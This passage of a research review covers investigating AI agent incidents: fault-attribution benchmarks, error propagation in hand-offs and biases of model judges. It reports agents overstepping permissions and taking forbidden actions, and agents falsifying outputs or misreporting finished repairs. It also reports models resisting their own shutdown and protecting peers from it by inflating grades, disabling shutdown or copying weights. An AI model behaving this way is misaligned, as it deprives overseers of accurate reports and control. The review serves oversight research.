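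Something similar can happen in an investigation when no single transcript reveals a pattern. METR's team misunderstood the term "PHASEONE" until it had the fuller set of records. A reader that sees such a name once has little reason to report it, and if no reader reports it, the coordinator can't notice that it keeps coming up. So the coordinator should be able to search the transcripts as well as the readers' notes. Simple facts should be passed on more reliably. In the 13 games that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two attempts, its chain lost almost nothing.

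A summary can also keep a fact but leave out what follows from it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used office tasks in which an approval was missing and a reviewing agent had correctly said so. Another agent then wrote a hand-off, and a third acted on it. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the hand-offs no longer treated the missing approval as a reason to stop, and the third agent took the forbidden action 31.9% of the time. Some hand-offs still mentioned the approval but called it a formality.

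These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work, because some versions of the test pushed agents towards this mistake, for example by repeating that the risk was low, and the last agent had to treat the hand-off as authoritative. The effects of the repairs are more informative. In one comparison, adding the missing prerequisite to the hand-off only lowered the rate at which agents took the forbidden action from 81.2% to 73.4%, but adding an explicit stop label lowered it to zero.

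An analysis agent could use the same kind of label for unconfirmed findings, such as the experiment in one of METR's write-ups that may never have happened. "Do not report as an event until someone finds the command" would be harder for the next agent to overlook than "not confirmed".

Summaries can add things, too. When an agent runs out of context, it often writes a summary for itself and continues from that. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that 1.2–2.4% of these summaries contained a restriction that the record didn't support, and 0.1–1.3% contained such a permission. The real rates could be higher, because the AI readers that confirmed these cases saw only summaries that a set of rules had flagged. At a rate of 2%, a hundred summaries have an 87% chance of including at least one invented restriction, if the errors are independent. An invented rule such as "ignore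 messages from test accounts" could remove a whole class of evidence from an investigation.

The paper also cites a more worrying OpenAI finding that, during training, some summaries contained instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says better grading lowered the rate in later runs. METR's team couldn't rule out that its analysis agents had lied, and summaries like these are one place to look for evidence of this.

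### False claims that outlive their source

The experiments described so far didn't plant the agents' mistakes. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), researchers gave each agent part of the evidence and had the group work out the facts by talking. Groups of honest agents could do this, but they did much worse when a single deceptive agent held a key piece of evidence. Honest agents could keep repeating the false evidence even after the deceiver had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the group less likely to agree on the false answer, but didn't lead it to agree on the right one.

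Agents can also mistake repetition of a false claim for evidence that it is true. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes honest agents that accept a planted claim, remember it and republish it. Other agents then find it and treat it as support.

The falsified command outputs in the Hugging Face transcripts could spread through a delegation tree in the same way. If three group agents mention the same false output, the coordinator may count it as three pieces of evidence. If every claim cited the original transcript and line, the coordinator could tell whether the agents had found three separate outputs or repeated the same one.

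Passing text between agents doesn't always make it less reliable, though. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 experiments with chains of agents that used different models. In chains of three, a score for factually inconsistent claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, possibly because later agents removed true statements along with false ones. That might do more harm than good when an investigator is looking for a rare event.

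There is less evidence about coordinators that accept reports without checking them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which later agents in a sequence gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. These individual examples show that the failures happen, but not how often.

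### Dividing up an investigation

Reading transcripts is more like the financial task than the Minecraft one, because a reader can finish one transcript without waiting for anyone else. Starting a fresh agent for each batch also seems to do little harm if the agent gets the original records. In Liu's test of the ten games where GPT-6 Astra's chain lost the most, new agents with the full record did slightly better than the agent that had made every attempt itself.

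Judging causes is harder to divide among agents. Whether a subject agent invented a technique or copied it depends on what other agents posted earlier, which its own transcript may not show. If a coordinator splits that question among twelve group agents, it will probably get twelve partial answers. I think the coordinator should divide only the search for relevant passages, then give all the passages to one agent that can also read the full transcripts. None of these experiments tests that arrangement on a real incident, but it avoids both the needless division that hurt the Minecraft teams and the repeated summarising that hurt Liu's chains.

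A checking agent may also be less useful for questions about causes. In most of these experiments, researchers could score the result against a known answer, and for some tasks the agents could test their own work, for example by running software. But a coordinator has no simple test for why agents attacked Hugging Face, and a plausible explanation that the checker accepts may still be wrong. Investigators therefore can't use the gain from verification in ChatDev to estimate how much a checker would improve a finding about motive.

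The best number of agents depends on how much they have to talk to each other. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) had agents build web applications and found that they used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight, although this doesn't measure accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested two models in teams of up to nine agents, and with one of the models, teams of seven did best. Agents that read transcripts don't need to coordinate with each other, so an investigation can probably use far more of them, as long as the agents they report to can handle the reports.

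It might also be a mistake for investigators to save money by having a cheap model read the transcripts and an expensive one write the conclusions. On web research, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams with strong sub-agents did better than those with a strong coordinator, for all three companies' models. If the cheap model misses a warning in a transcript, the expensive one won't be able to take it into account unless it reads the transcript itself.

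## Benchmarks of fault-finding and repair

The case reports give no error rates for AI investigators, but benchmarks do, because the people who build them know the right answers. Some benchmarks test whether a model can find the fault in another agent's log, and others test whether an agent can diagnose and repair a broken computer service.

### Scoring an answer

A test of fault attribution gives a model the log of a failed run and asks which agent was responsible and at which step. Agent-level accuracy is the share of runs in which the model names the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. Step-level accuracy is usually much lower, partly because a run has more steps than agents. According to the survey of earlier work in *CatchBench* (2026), some researchers count an answer as correct only if both the agent and the step are right.

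A model can also name the right step for the wrong reason. For example, it might cite a clumsy search query when the real mistake at that step was a wrong date. To catch this, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used a language model to compare each stated reason and proposed correction with those of human annotators.

A common definition of the decisive step in a failed run is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This definition depends on a hypothetical corrected run, but models usually identify the step by reading the log of the failed one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a finished log can't show whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it.

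### A wrong assumption at step 3

In an invented example, a team of agents has to delete a company's inactive customer accounts.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 | A planning agent sees accounts with status 0 and writes "status 0 means inactive". In this database, it means that the account has no restrictions. |
| 4–14 | Other agents build a list of 4,000 "inactive accounts" |
| 15 | A reviewing agent confirms that every account on the list has status 0, and approves it |
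| 27 | A deletion agent deletes the accounts |
| 28 | Customers can't log in, and an alarm goes off |

Someone who reads backwards from the alarm will probably blame step 27, because the damage happened there. Step 3 looks like an ordinary remark, and every later step seems to confirm it because the other agents relied on it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a conventional program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, whereas an agent can continue for many steps before an early bad decision has visible consequences.

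Computer services have a similar problem. A fault in one component spreads to others, and *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) shows that a component that only shows the effects can look more abnormal than a true root cause.

If the company blames step 27, it might make the deletion agent ask for confirmation. That wouldn't help, because anyone would confirm a list that a reviewer had approved.

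### Re-running from a changed step

To test whether step 3 caused the deletion, investigators can restore the system to its state just before that step, correct the note, and let the agents continue. Models respond differently between runs, so investigators should do this many times, and also re-run the agents from the same point without changing anything. If the agents deleted live accounts in 17 of 20 unchanged re-runs but only one of 20 with the corrected note, that would be strong evidence that the note mattered. But if only 60% of unchanged re-runs ended in the deletion, a single corrected run without it would be weak evidence, since 40% of unchanged re-runs also avoid it.

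The deletion also would not have happened if the reviewer had looked up the meaning of status 0 at step 15, or if the deletion agent had refused at step 27. Re-running shows which changes would have prevented the failure, but a benchmark has to name one step as the cause, so it needs a convention. The common definition picks the earliest, which is step 3. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns the failure to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the mistake and missed it, which here would probably mean step 15. The company could repair all three steps, whichever one the benchmark names.

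The result of an edit can be misleading, because a new message at step 3 might make the agents more cautious in general, whatever it says about status 0. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's REFLECT method checks for this by also trying a placebo message and a correction at the wrong step.

The step at which the re-run starts also matters. If investigators restored the system at step 20 and corrected only the note, the faulty list would still exist, and the agents might delete the accounts anyway. Mistakes can leave a lot of damage behind. In a test of software repair that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each started from a clean copy of the code, and 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work.

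Restoring a system exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases. When they failed 20% of the time, it differed in 20 cases. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed, and saving that position fixed the problem. Comparing restored copies would not have revealed it, because five copies of each state always agreed with each other. The differences never changed the final result, and the experiment used a fixed script instead of a language model, so it doesn't show how often this would mislead an investigator. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported measurement of how closely restored runs match the original for any of the re-running methods they reviewed.

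Anthropic did a test of this kind when it re-ran Mythos 5 with edited evidence, and the results overturned an explanation that had seemed reasonable from the transcript.

### Scores on agents' logs

Scores on early fault-finding benchmarks were low. Who&When (2025) contains 184 failed runs labelled by people. The best method at the time identified the agent at fault in about half of them and the step where the error occurred in far fewer. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 long logs, also labelled by people. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on them.

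Missing information caused part of the difficulty. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote, but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues judge that developers couldn't reliably find the fault from such logs in at least 21% of the cases. They collected 220 failures from three agent systems, with the inputs included. An agent that searched these complete logs correctly identified the agent at fault 66% of the time and the faulty step 30% of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those rates fell to 54% and 17%. An investigator should therefore ask for the briefs that subject agents received as well as their output.

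The method of reading also made a difference:

| How the model reads the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62% | 28% |
| One step at a time | 61% | 17% |
| Halving | 39% | 13% |
| Searching the log as an agent | 66% | 30% |
| Searching, then re-running from suspected steps | 67% | 33% |

With the halving method, the model decides which half of the log contains the fault, then repeats this on that half until one step is left. A log of 64 steps takes six decisions, and all of them have to be right. A model that gets each one right 70% of the time would find the faulty step 12% of the time. Reading one step at a time probably does badly because the model has to judge each step before seeing what it led to.

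Re-running improved step-level accuracy by only three points, or about seven of the 220 runs. The method tested only steps the agent had suspected from reading, so it could rule out a wrongly suspected step but was unlikely to find a cause the agent had overlooked.

These figures are from tests that also gave the model the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the searching agent's step-level accuracy fell from 30% to 26%. Incident investigations fall between these two conditions, because the harm is usually known but the right course of action may not be.

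Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. *ReCast* (October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on Who&When and on the logs that Chen and colleagues collected. When it read the logs one step at a time, the model named the faulty step in 16% to 32% of runs, depending on the set of logs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports higher scores on other benchmarks, with Claude Sonnet 5 finding the faulty step in 57% of one set of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro finding it in 61% of another. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the best current systems may do better.

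Incident transcripts are also much longer than most of these logs. The runs on which Claude Sonnet 5 scored 57% had only 30 steps each. Longer logs usually make the cause of a failure more ambiguous because more steps separate the two, according to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). For logs too long for a context window, *SAFARI* gives the model tools to search the log and a memory to store what it finds. This is closer to how METR's analysis agents worked than reading a whole log at once.

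### Inserted faults that give themselves away

Labelling failures by hand is slow, and people disagree. Before the annotators of Chen and colleagues' logs discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A model's answer is therefore sometimes defensible even when it contradicts the label, though this probably explains only part of the low scores.

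*Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to Who&When, avoids the problem by creating failures. It replays a successful run up to some step, inserts one error, and lets the run continue. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes.

But Xu and Gao found that a model can spot many of these errors without understanding the run. They trained a simple classifier on the words in a step and had it classify each step separately. In one agent system it picked the faulty step in all 311 runs, and in another it was right 95% of the time. In one inserted error, an agent declared a book ready to be placed before it had found one. A reader has to compare that step with earlier ones to recognise the mistake, but the classifier did not use the earlier steps.

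Another clue in the system with 311 runs was that the agent's recorded reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels found the error nearly 100% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. The accuracy of general-purpose models fell by at most nine points. This matters for anyone training a specialist investigator. *AgenTracer* trained a small model partly on inserted faults that beat much larger models on Who&When by up to 18%. This result is more convincing than a high score on inserted faults would be, because the Who&When failures did not come from the same procedure.

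Fault-finding methods can rank differently on natural failures, which agents produce by themselves, than on inserted ones. On the AFTraj benchmark, a word classifier found 66% of inserted faults and 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of inserted faults and 55% of natural ones. The two kinds of failure came largely from different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, an investigator choosing a model should give more weight to its score on natural failures.

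The subject agents in these benchmarks also don't usually try to hide anything. Their logs may be confusing, but a command's recorded output is generally its real output, unlike in the falsified transcripts that METR found. Accuracy would presumably be lower if agents had falsified the evidence. In that case, re-running would help as long as the restored system doesn't contain the false records too, because it doesn't rely on the agent's account.

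### Diagnosing and repairing computer services

Benchmarks of failing computer services have larger records, and some let agents act on their conclusions. Agents in OpenRCA only have to find the cause of each failure. It has 335 failures with 68 gigabytes of records, and the best model at first solved about 11%, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). AIOpsLab, from Microsoft Research, injects a fault into a running service, and agents have to detect, locate, explain and repair it, according to *RIVA* (2026). ITBench has 94 scenarios, and early agents succeeded at 13.8% of those about keeping services running, according to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026).

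Those scores are now out of date. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) included 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench in a new benchmark, and the best agent repaired 83% of them. Some of the old tests were easy to pass without a real repair, though. ITBench counts a problem as solved when its alert clears, and a script that repeatedly restarts components can clear the alert in 8 of 18 repair problems.

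SREGym has 90 problems and scores diagnosis and repair separately. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, diagnosed 73% of them correctly and repaired 76%, but did both in only 61% of runs. In 12% of runs it diagnosed the problem but failed to repair it, and about a fifth of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Agents sometimes recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy, or kept trying things until the service recovered. That may be fine in an emergency, but a working repair doesn't prove the diagnosis was right.

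Clark and colleagues also added minor disturbances unrelated to the main fault. Claude Code's rate of correct diagnosis fell from 73% to 63%, while its repair rate barely changed. All the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, and some disregarded evidence they had found of the real cause because it didn't fit that anomaly. When a disk produced read errors, the agents blamed the application's code, and none proposed checking the disk.

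An agent can also name the right cause without evidence for it. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which agents named the right cause 76% of the time but scored 38% on having the evidence to support it. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that OpenRCA's successor also found that a large share of correct answers were ungrounded. An investigator who doesn't know the true cause can judge an answer only by its evidence, so the evidence scores are probably more relevant than the scores for naming the cause.

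Sometimes the records don't contain the evidence needed to identify a root cause. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) separates failures of reasoning from gaps in the data by giving an agent the right answer and asking it to trace a path to that answer through the records. If the agent finds no supporting signal, the data are ambiguous. Investigators could use this test to decide whether to reread their records or ask for more, but an agent that knows the answer may see support for it in almost anything.

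### Repairs that do harm

Incident-Arena, from October 2026, tests repair more strictly. Agents get an hour to fix a faulty application while simulated customers use it. To pass, a repair has to restore normal service, survive a restart or a repeat of the trigger, leave protected data intact, and use only changes the agent is permitted to make. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed about 64% of the time at its best setting.

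Of 3,000 runs across ten models, 1,948 failed. In 448 runs, or 15% of the total, the agent changed a setting it had no permission to change, usually in a part of the system unrelated to the fault. In 782 runs, the repair worked when the agent declared it finished but later stopped working.

In 1,638 runs, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of the failed runs, the service hadn't recovered when the agent stopped, often because the agent hadn't cleared up damage such as duplicate records. In most of the rest, the agent failed a safety check, for instance by setting a limit correctly and then raising it too far. Increasing reasoning from the lowest to the highest setting improved the pass rate of eight models only from 39% to 44%, a gain that could be due to chance, and more than doubled the cost.

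Fu and colleagues cite other tests that also found harmful repairs. In one, between 40% and 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. In another, human database administrators safely repaired 93% of scenarios, compared with 18% for the best automated system.

Unnecessary repairs are harder to find in these results, because a benchmark can measure them properly only if some of its systems are healthy. Of the thirteen benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compare, including their own, only one fully includes healthy systems, and it doesn't let agents repair anything. So there is little evidence on how often an agent asked to fix a fault would repair something that was already working.

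### When several causes interact

Most attribution benchmarks require an answer that blames one agent and one step, but incidents often have several causes. OpenAI and METR between them identified three causes of the Hugging Face attack, including the rewards used in training.

Some benchmarks ask for every faulty agent. *POIROT* (2026) introduces one that counts an answer as correct only if it names exactly the faulty agents. Xu and Gao show that a measure that gives partial credit can barely distinguish a model's answers from blaming every agent. On the Aegis benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored 50% on such a measure, and blaming every agent in every run scored 49%. When only the exact set counted, GPT-4.1 was right in 21% of runs and blaming everyone was right in 1.5%. An incident report that lists every conceivable cause could likewise look thorough without helping anyone decide what to repair.

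Agents also tend to stop at the first real cause they find. One kind of failure in SREGym requires two conditions, such as an application that retries failed requests too aggressively and a brief shortage of computing power. The retries then keep the system overloaded even after the shortage ends. No agent identified both conditions in any of these problems. Twelve of Incident-Arena's tasks had more than one fault, and in 595 runs the agent carried out only part of the solution. The agents declared 549 of those runs complete, but only 15 passed. An investigator should therefore keep looking for other causes after confirming one.

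Interacting causes also complicate re-running. If a failure needs both A and B, removing either one prevents it, so each looks like the whole cause. If either A or B is enough to cause the failure, removing just one changes nothing, so both look harmless until investigators remove them together.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles interactions between steps with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much difference each step makes when combined with different sets of other steps. In both cases above, A and B would get equal shares of the blame. The method has so far been validated only on artificial examples with known causes, and the number of combinations to test doubles with each additional possible cause. Ten possible causes give 1,024 combinations, so running each one 20 times would take more than 20,000 re-runs.

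For an incident like the Hugging Face attack, each re-run might involve over a thousand agents and their message board. Re-runs can't test some causes, such as what the model learned from its training rewards, because restoring a transcript doesn't undo that learning. Testing that cause would mean training another model. Investigators could still study smaller questions, such as whether a single agent looks for ways to fool the scorer when its task is solvable.

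Investigators could use fewer re-runs by having analysis agents propose causes from the transcripts, then removing the most plausible ones singly and in pairs. Ten candidates would require 55 tests, or 1,100 re-runs at 20 per test. This would identify the causes when either of two can produce the failure alone, but not when any of three can, and it would miss any cause the agents didn't propose.

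## Experiments on whether models share errors and favour each other

When METR's second analysis agent reviewed the misleading write-up of the malicious pull request, it excused the behaviour even further. At least three mechanisms could explain this. Both agents ran on the same model, so they may have made the same mistake for the same reason. The model may have been lenient towards an agent that resembled it. Or the agents may have believed the reasoning in the transcript, and might have done so regardless of who wrote it.

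These mechanisms have different remedies. An unrelated model should make fewer of the same mistakes. But if language models tend to believe confident narration, an unrelated model probably will too, and hiding the narration would help more. Most experiments on these mechanisms use a model as a judge to grade another model's work.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took only the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. Counting every match would have made all accurate models look alike, because two models that both answer a question correctly always give the same answer.

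| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Choosing models from different developers only modestly reduced how often they gave the same wrong answer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with different developers and different architectures (the basic designs of their networks) gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time when both were wrong. A shared developer added about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture about 8. Choosing models that differ in both would remove only about a third of the agreement above chance. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the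 time when both were wrong.

Models from different developers can also be closely related. One Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two. An investigator who wants an unrelated model should probably test for similarity rather than rely on the developer's name.

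Faulty answer keys could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. Suppose that 5% of questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and that two models each make real mistakes on another 5%, independently. Both models would give the same right answer to most of the faulty questions and be marked wrong. About 95% of the errors they appeared to share would then be correct answers. This distortion grows as models become more accurate.

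Kim, Garg and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured the models' errors against human ratings. This task is closer to an investigator's work because it calls for judgement. For two models of average accuracy from different developers, the correlation between errors was about 0.65, and a shared developer made no clear difference. This figure may be too high as well, because human ratings are subjective. If a human rater was unusually harsh about one applicant, every model would appear to err in the same direction. An investigator who compared two models with one person's reading of the transcripts would have the same problem.

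In a simulation based on these ratings, each company picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 companies, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Independent choices would have left out only 0.3%, so the 20 companies behaved more like five or six independent ones. Many of the rejected applicants may have deserved rejection, and some companies had picked the same model, so this result doesn't measure error. But it suggests that when one analysis agent drops a finding as unimportant, agents running on other developers' models will often drop it too.

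### A measure of similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers right and wrong answers together. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree.

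In an invented example, three models examine ten failed runs. Each run involved a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer, and the reviewer was always at fault.

| Runs | Model A blames | Model B blames | Model C blames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Reviewer | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| 7 | Planner | Planner | Coder |
| 8 | Planner | Planner | Tester |
| 9 | Planner | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| 10 | Reviewer | Planner | Planner |

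Each model is right in seven of the ten runs. Two independent models with that accuracy would both be right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of runs and both be wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. When both were wrong, they would blame the same one of the three innocent agents a third of the time, which adds 3 percentage points of agreement. The two models would therefore agree in 52% of runs by chance.

A and B agree in eight runs, so their similarity is (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. A and C agree in six, which gives about 0.17. An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each model was right, and gives both pairs 0.52. The difference would matter to an investigator. In runs 7 and 8, A and B blame the same innocent agent, so comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the mistake. A and C are also both wrong about those runs, but they contradict each other, which gives the investigator a reason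 to look.

Goel and colleagues' full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer. If one model is 51% sure that the planner was at fault and another is 49% sure, their top answers may differ even though their probabilities are nearly the same. CAPA calculates how often the two models' answers would match if each model drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

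Investigators could calculate this score for candidate analysts using failures whose causes they already know. They would need far more than ten failures, because a single changed answer in the example can move the score by about 0.2.

### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of other developers' models in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which include practically any model an investigator would use. Preliminary results also suggest that a different network architecture may not be enough to make a model's mistakes different.

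If the trend continues, better examiners will each miss fewer faults, but the faults they miss will be more likely to overlap. The trend may not continue, and faulty answer keys could have exaggerated it. The models in both studies predate 2026. The newer evidence in earlier sections is consistent with the trend but does not measure it. For example, the nine judges that Kohli tested in 2026 were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

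All of these tests have short answers that a program can compare. Reports on transcripts are free text, which Goel and colleagues name as a limitation of their measure. Two analysis agents could describe the same event differently and still share an important error, such as accepting that a message board can authorise an attack.

### When a judge overrates its relatives

Goel and colleagues also tested whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers to exam questions as right or wrong without seeing the answer key. The larger of two Qwen models from Alibaba marked the smaller one's answers as right 71% of the time and those of a Llama model from Meta as right 67% of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

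All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between marks and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and similarity generally had a larger effect on the marks of smaller judges. They point out that these results don't establish causation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

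A judge can appear to favour similar models simply because it shares their errors. Suppose a judge answers 70% of questions correctly and marks another model's answer correct whenever it matches its own. It would give a copy of itself 100% and a perfect model 70%. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a milder version of this when they used models' own answers as the answer key. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate models. Much of the apparent favouritism could therefore be shared error, and telling a judge to be impartial wouldn't correct mistakes it doesn't detect.

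*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) distinguishes self-preference, in which a model favours its own output over text by people or other models, from self-recognition, the ability to identify its own output. A model could have either without the other, so removing the author's name from a transcript may not remove the bias.

A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates legitimate self-preference, where the model's answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where it is objectively worse. Models that did better at a task were also better judges of it, and much of their self-preference was legitimate. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly where the judge did badly at the task. Stronger models made fewer errors but were more biased in favour of the ones they made. Having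 the judge reason at length before deciding reduced the harmful bias.

These results are less reassuring for an incident review than for ordinary grading, because a review selects the cases in which something went wrong. Suppose a model behaves properly in 95% of its runs and, when it judges those runs, approves all the proper behaviour but excuses half the misconduct. It would judge 97.5% of all runs correctly, but only about half of the runs that investigators give it after an incident. A high average score as a judge therefore isn't a good reason to let a model examine its own failures.

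### Protecting another model from shutdown

A judge can also recognise a failure but misreport it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested whether models protect another AI agent, their "peer", when following instructions would lead to its shutdown. The team's follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the set-up. The model works at a fictional company and reads a memory file about 47 rounds of games it has supposedly played with its peer. The file gives a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, depending on how well the peer cooperated. The model then gets an office task.

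| Task | What counts as protecting the peer |
|---|---|
| Grade the peer's finances, where the lowest grade means shutdown | Giving a higher grade than the losses justify |
| Score the peer's answers against a pass mark | Inflating the score above the pass mark |
| Score the answers, with access to the shutdown settings | Turning the shutdown off |
| Score the peer and shut it down if it fails, with or without human monitoring | Skipping the shutdown more often without monitoring |
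| Move or delete files before a server closes | Copying the peer's weights, the numbers that make up the model, to another server |

All eight models tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, protected their peers through various kinds of misconduct. They did this even for peers they recognised as uncooperative, and more often for cooperative ones. The highest rate in any condition was 99%, so typical rates could be much lower.

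The grading tasks most resemble an investigation. As a control, the researchers also measured how often a model inflated a grade when nothing mentioned shutdown, and subtracted that rate to isolate the effect of knowing the consequence. An investigator could therefore try to prevent this effect by not telling the analysis agent what will happen to the subject agent. This won't always work, since an agent that reads about a serious attack can guess that a shutdown might follow.

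The file tasks had no such control at first, so a model that copied any large, valuable-looking file would have counted as protecting its peer. In the follow-up, the model is told that the company no longer needs the peer's weights or a customer database of similar size, and the test compares how often it rescues each. If models rescued the database just as often, they would simply be cautious about deleting things. Its other controls remove a general instruction encouraging the model to plan and act without asking permission, replace the games with small talk about the weather and travel, or give the peer a name from another model family.

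Critics doubt that the experiments reveal much about cooperation between models. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that some argue the results may reflect how the researchers structured the tests, and that the models may have recognised a simulation. Apparent loyalty could also be statistical mimicry of human social behaviour, according to the article. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, thinks the more robust claim is that "models are just doing weird things".

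Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that "peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all". That answers the objection that the models were following instructions, but they may still have been role-playing, because a memory file about a trusted companion, followed by a task that would destroy the companion, resembles the start of a story about loyalty. In Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the researchers call peer-preservation a descriptive label that implies no consciousness or genuine intent.

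For an investigator, it matters more whether the behaviour would occur in a real review. Some of it also occurred in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two ordinary tools for running agents, where the models used real commands on simulated servers. The simulation was imperfect, and in 16 runs agents discovered that the weights file was almost entirely zeros, although the researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result.

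An independent team repeated the original experiments with five of the models and again found that models protected their peers, and protected cooperative peers more strongly. The rates of protection were less consistent, falling within 10 percentage points of the original figures for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but differing by more than 20 points for Gemini 3 Flash. More reasoning made protection more common in Gemini 3 Flash and less common in GPT 5.2.

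This team also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. It found no significant difference in how much the four tested models protected the human and the AI. This suggests that the models are reluctant to harm anyone they have a history with, and aren't especially loyal to other AIs. If so, a judge from another developer would be just as lenient, and it would be better not to tell the judge what happens after a low score.

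An analysis agent is rarely given a file describing a friendship with the agent it is investigating, so the published peer-preservation rates don't transfer directly. Rates in related experiments depend heavily on the prompt. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials in which models could interfere with their own shutdown to finish a task. How often they interfered varied with how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was, and with where it appeared in the prompt. The peer-preservation results are a good reason to test an analysis agent for leniency, but they don't show how much leniency to expect.

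### Judges that believe what agents write

Even a judge with no tie to the subject agent might accept its version of events. Using 800 runs of varied web tasks, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) isolated this effect by rewriting agents' stated reasoning while leaving their actions and the outputs they received unchanged. An accurate judge should have given the same verdict before and after, but the rewritten reasoning increased by up to 90% the rate at which leading models wrongly accepted a run as successful. If that is a relative increase, a false-acceptance rate of 20% would rise to 38%.

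Better instructions and more computing time for the judge reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The paper recommends judges that check an agent's claims against observable evidence. In an investigation, that would mean finding the command and its output before accepting that an agent did what it described.

The researchers changed the reasoning deliberately, so the effect may differ in size for reasoning that agents write normally during a task. But ordinary reasoning can also mislead, as Anthropic found when it tested its new monitor on the Mythos 5 incident.

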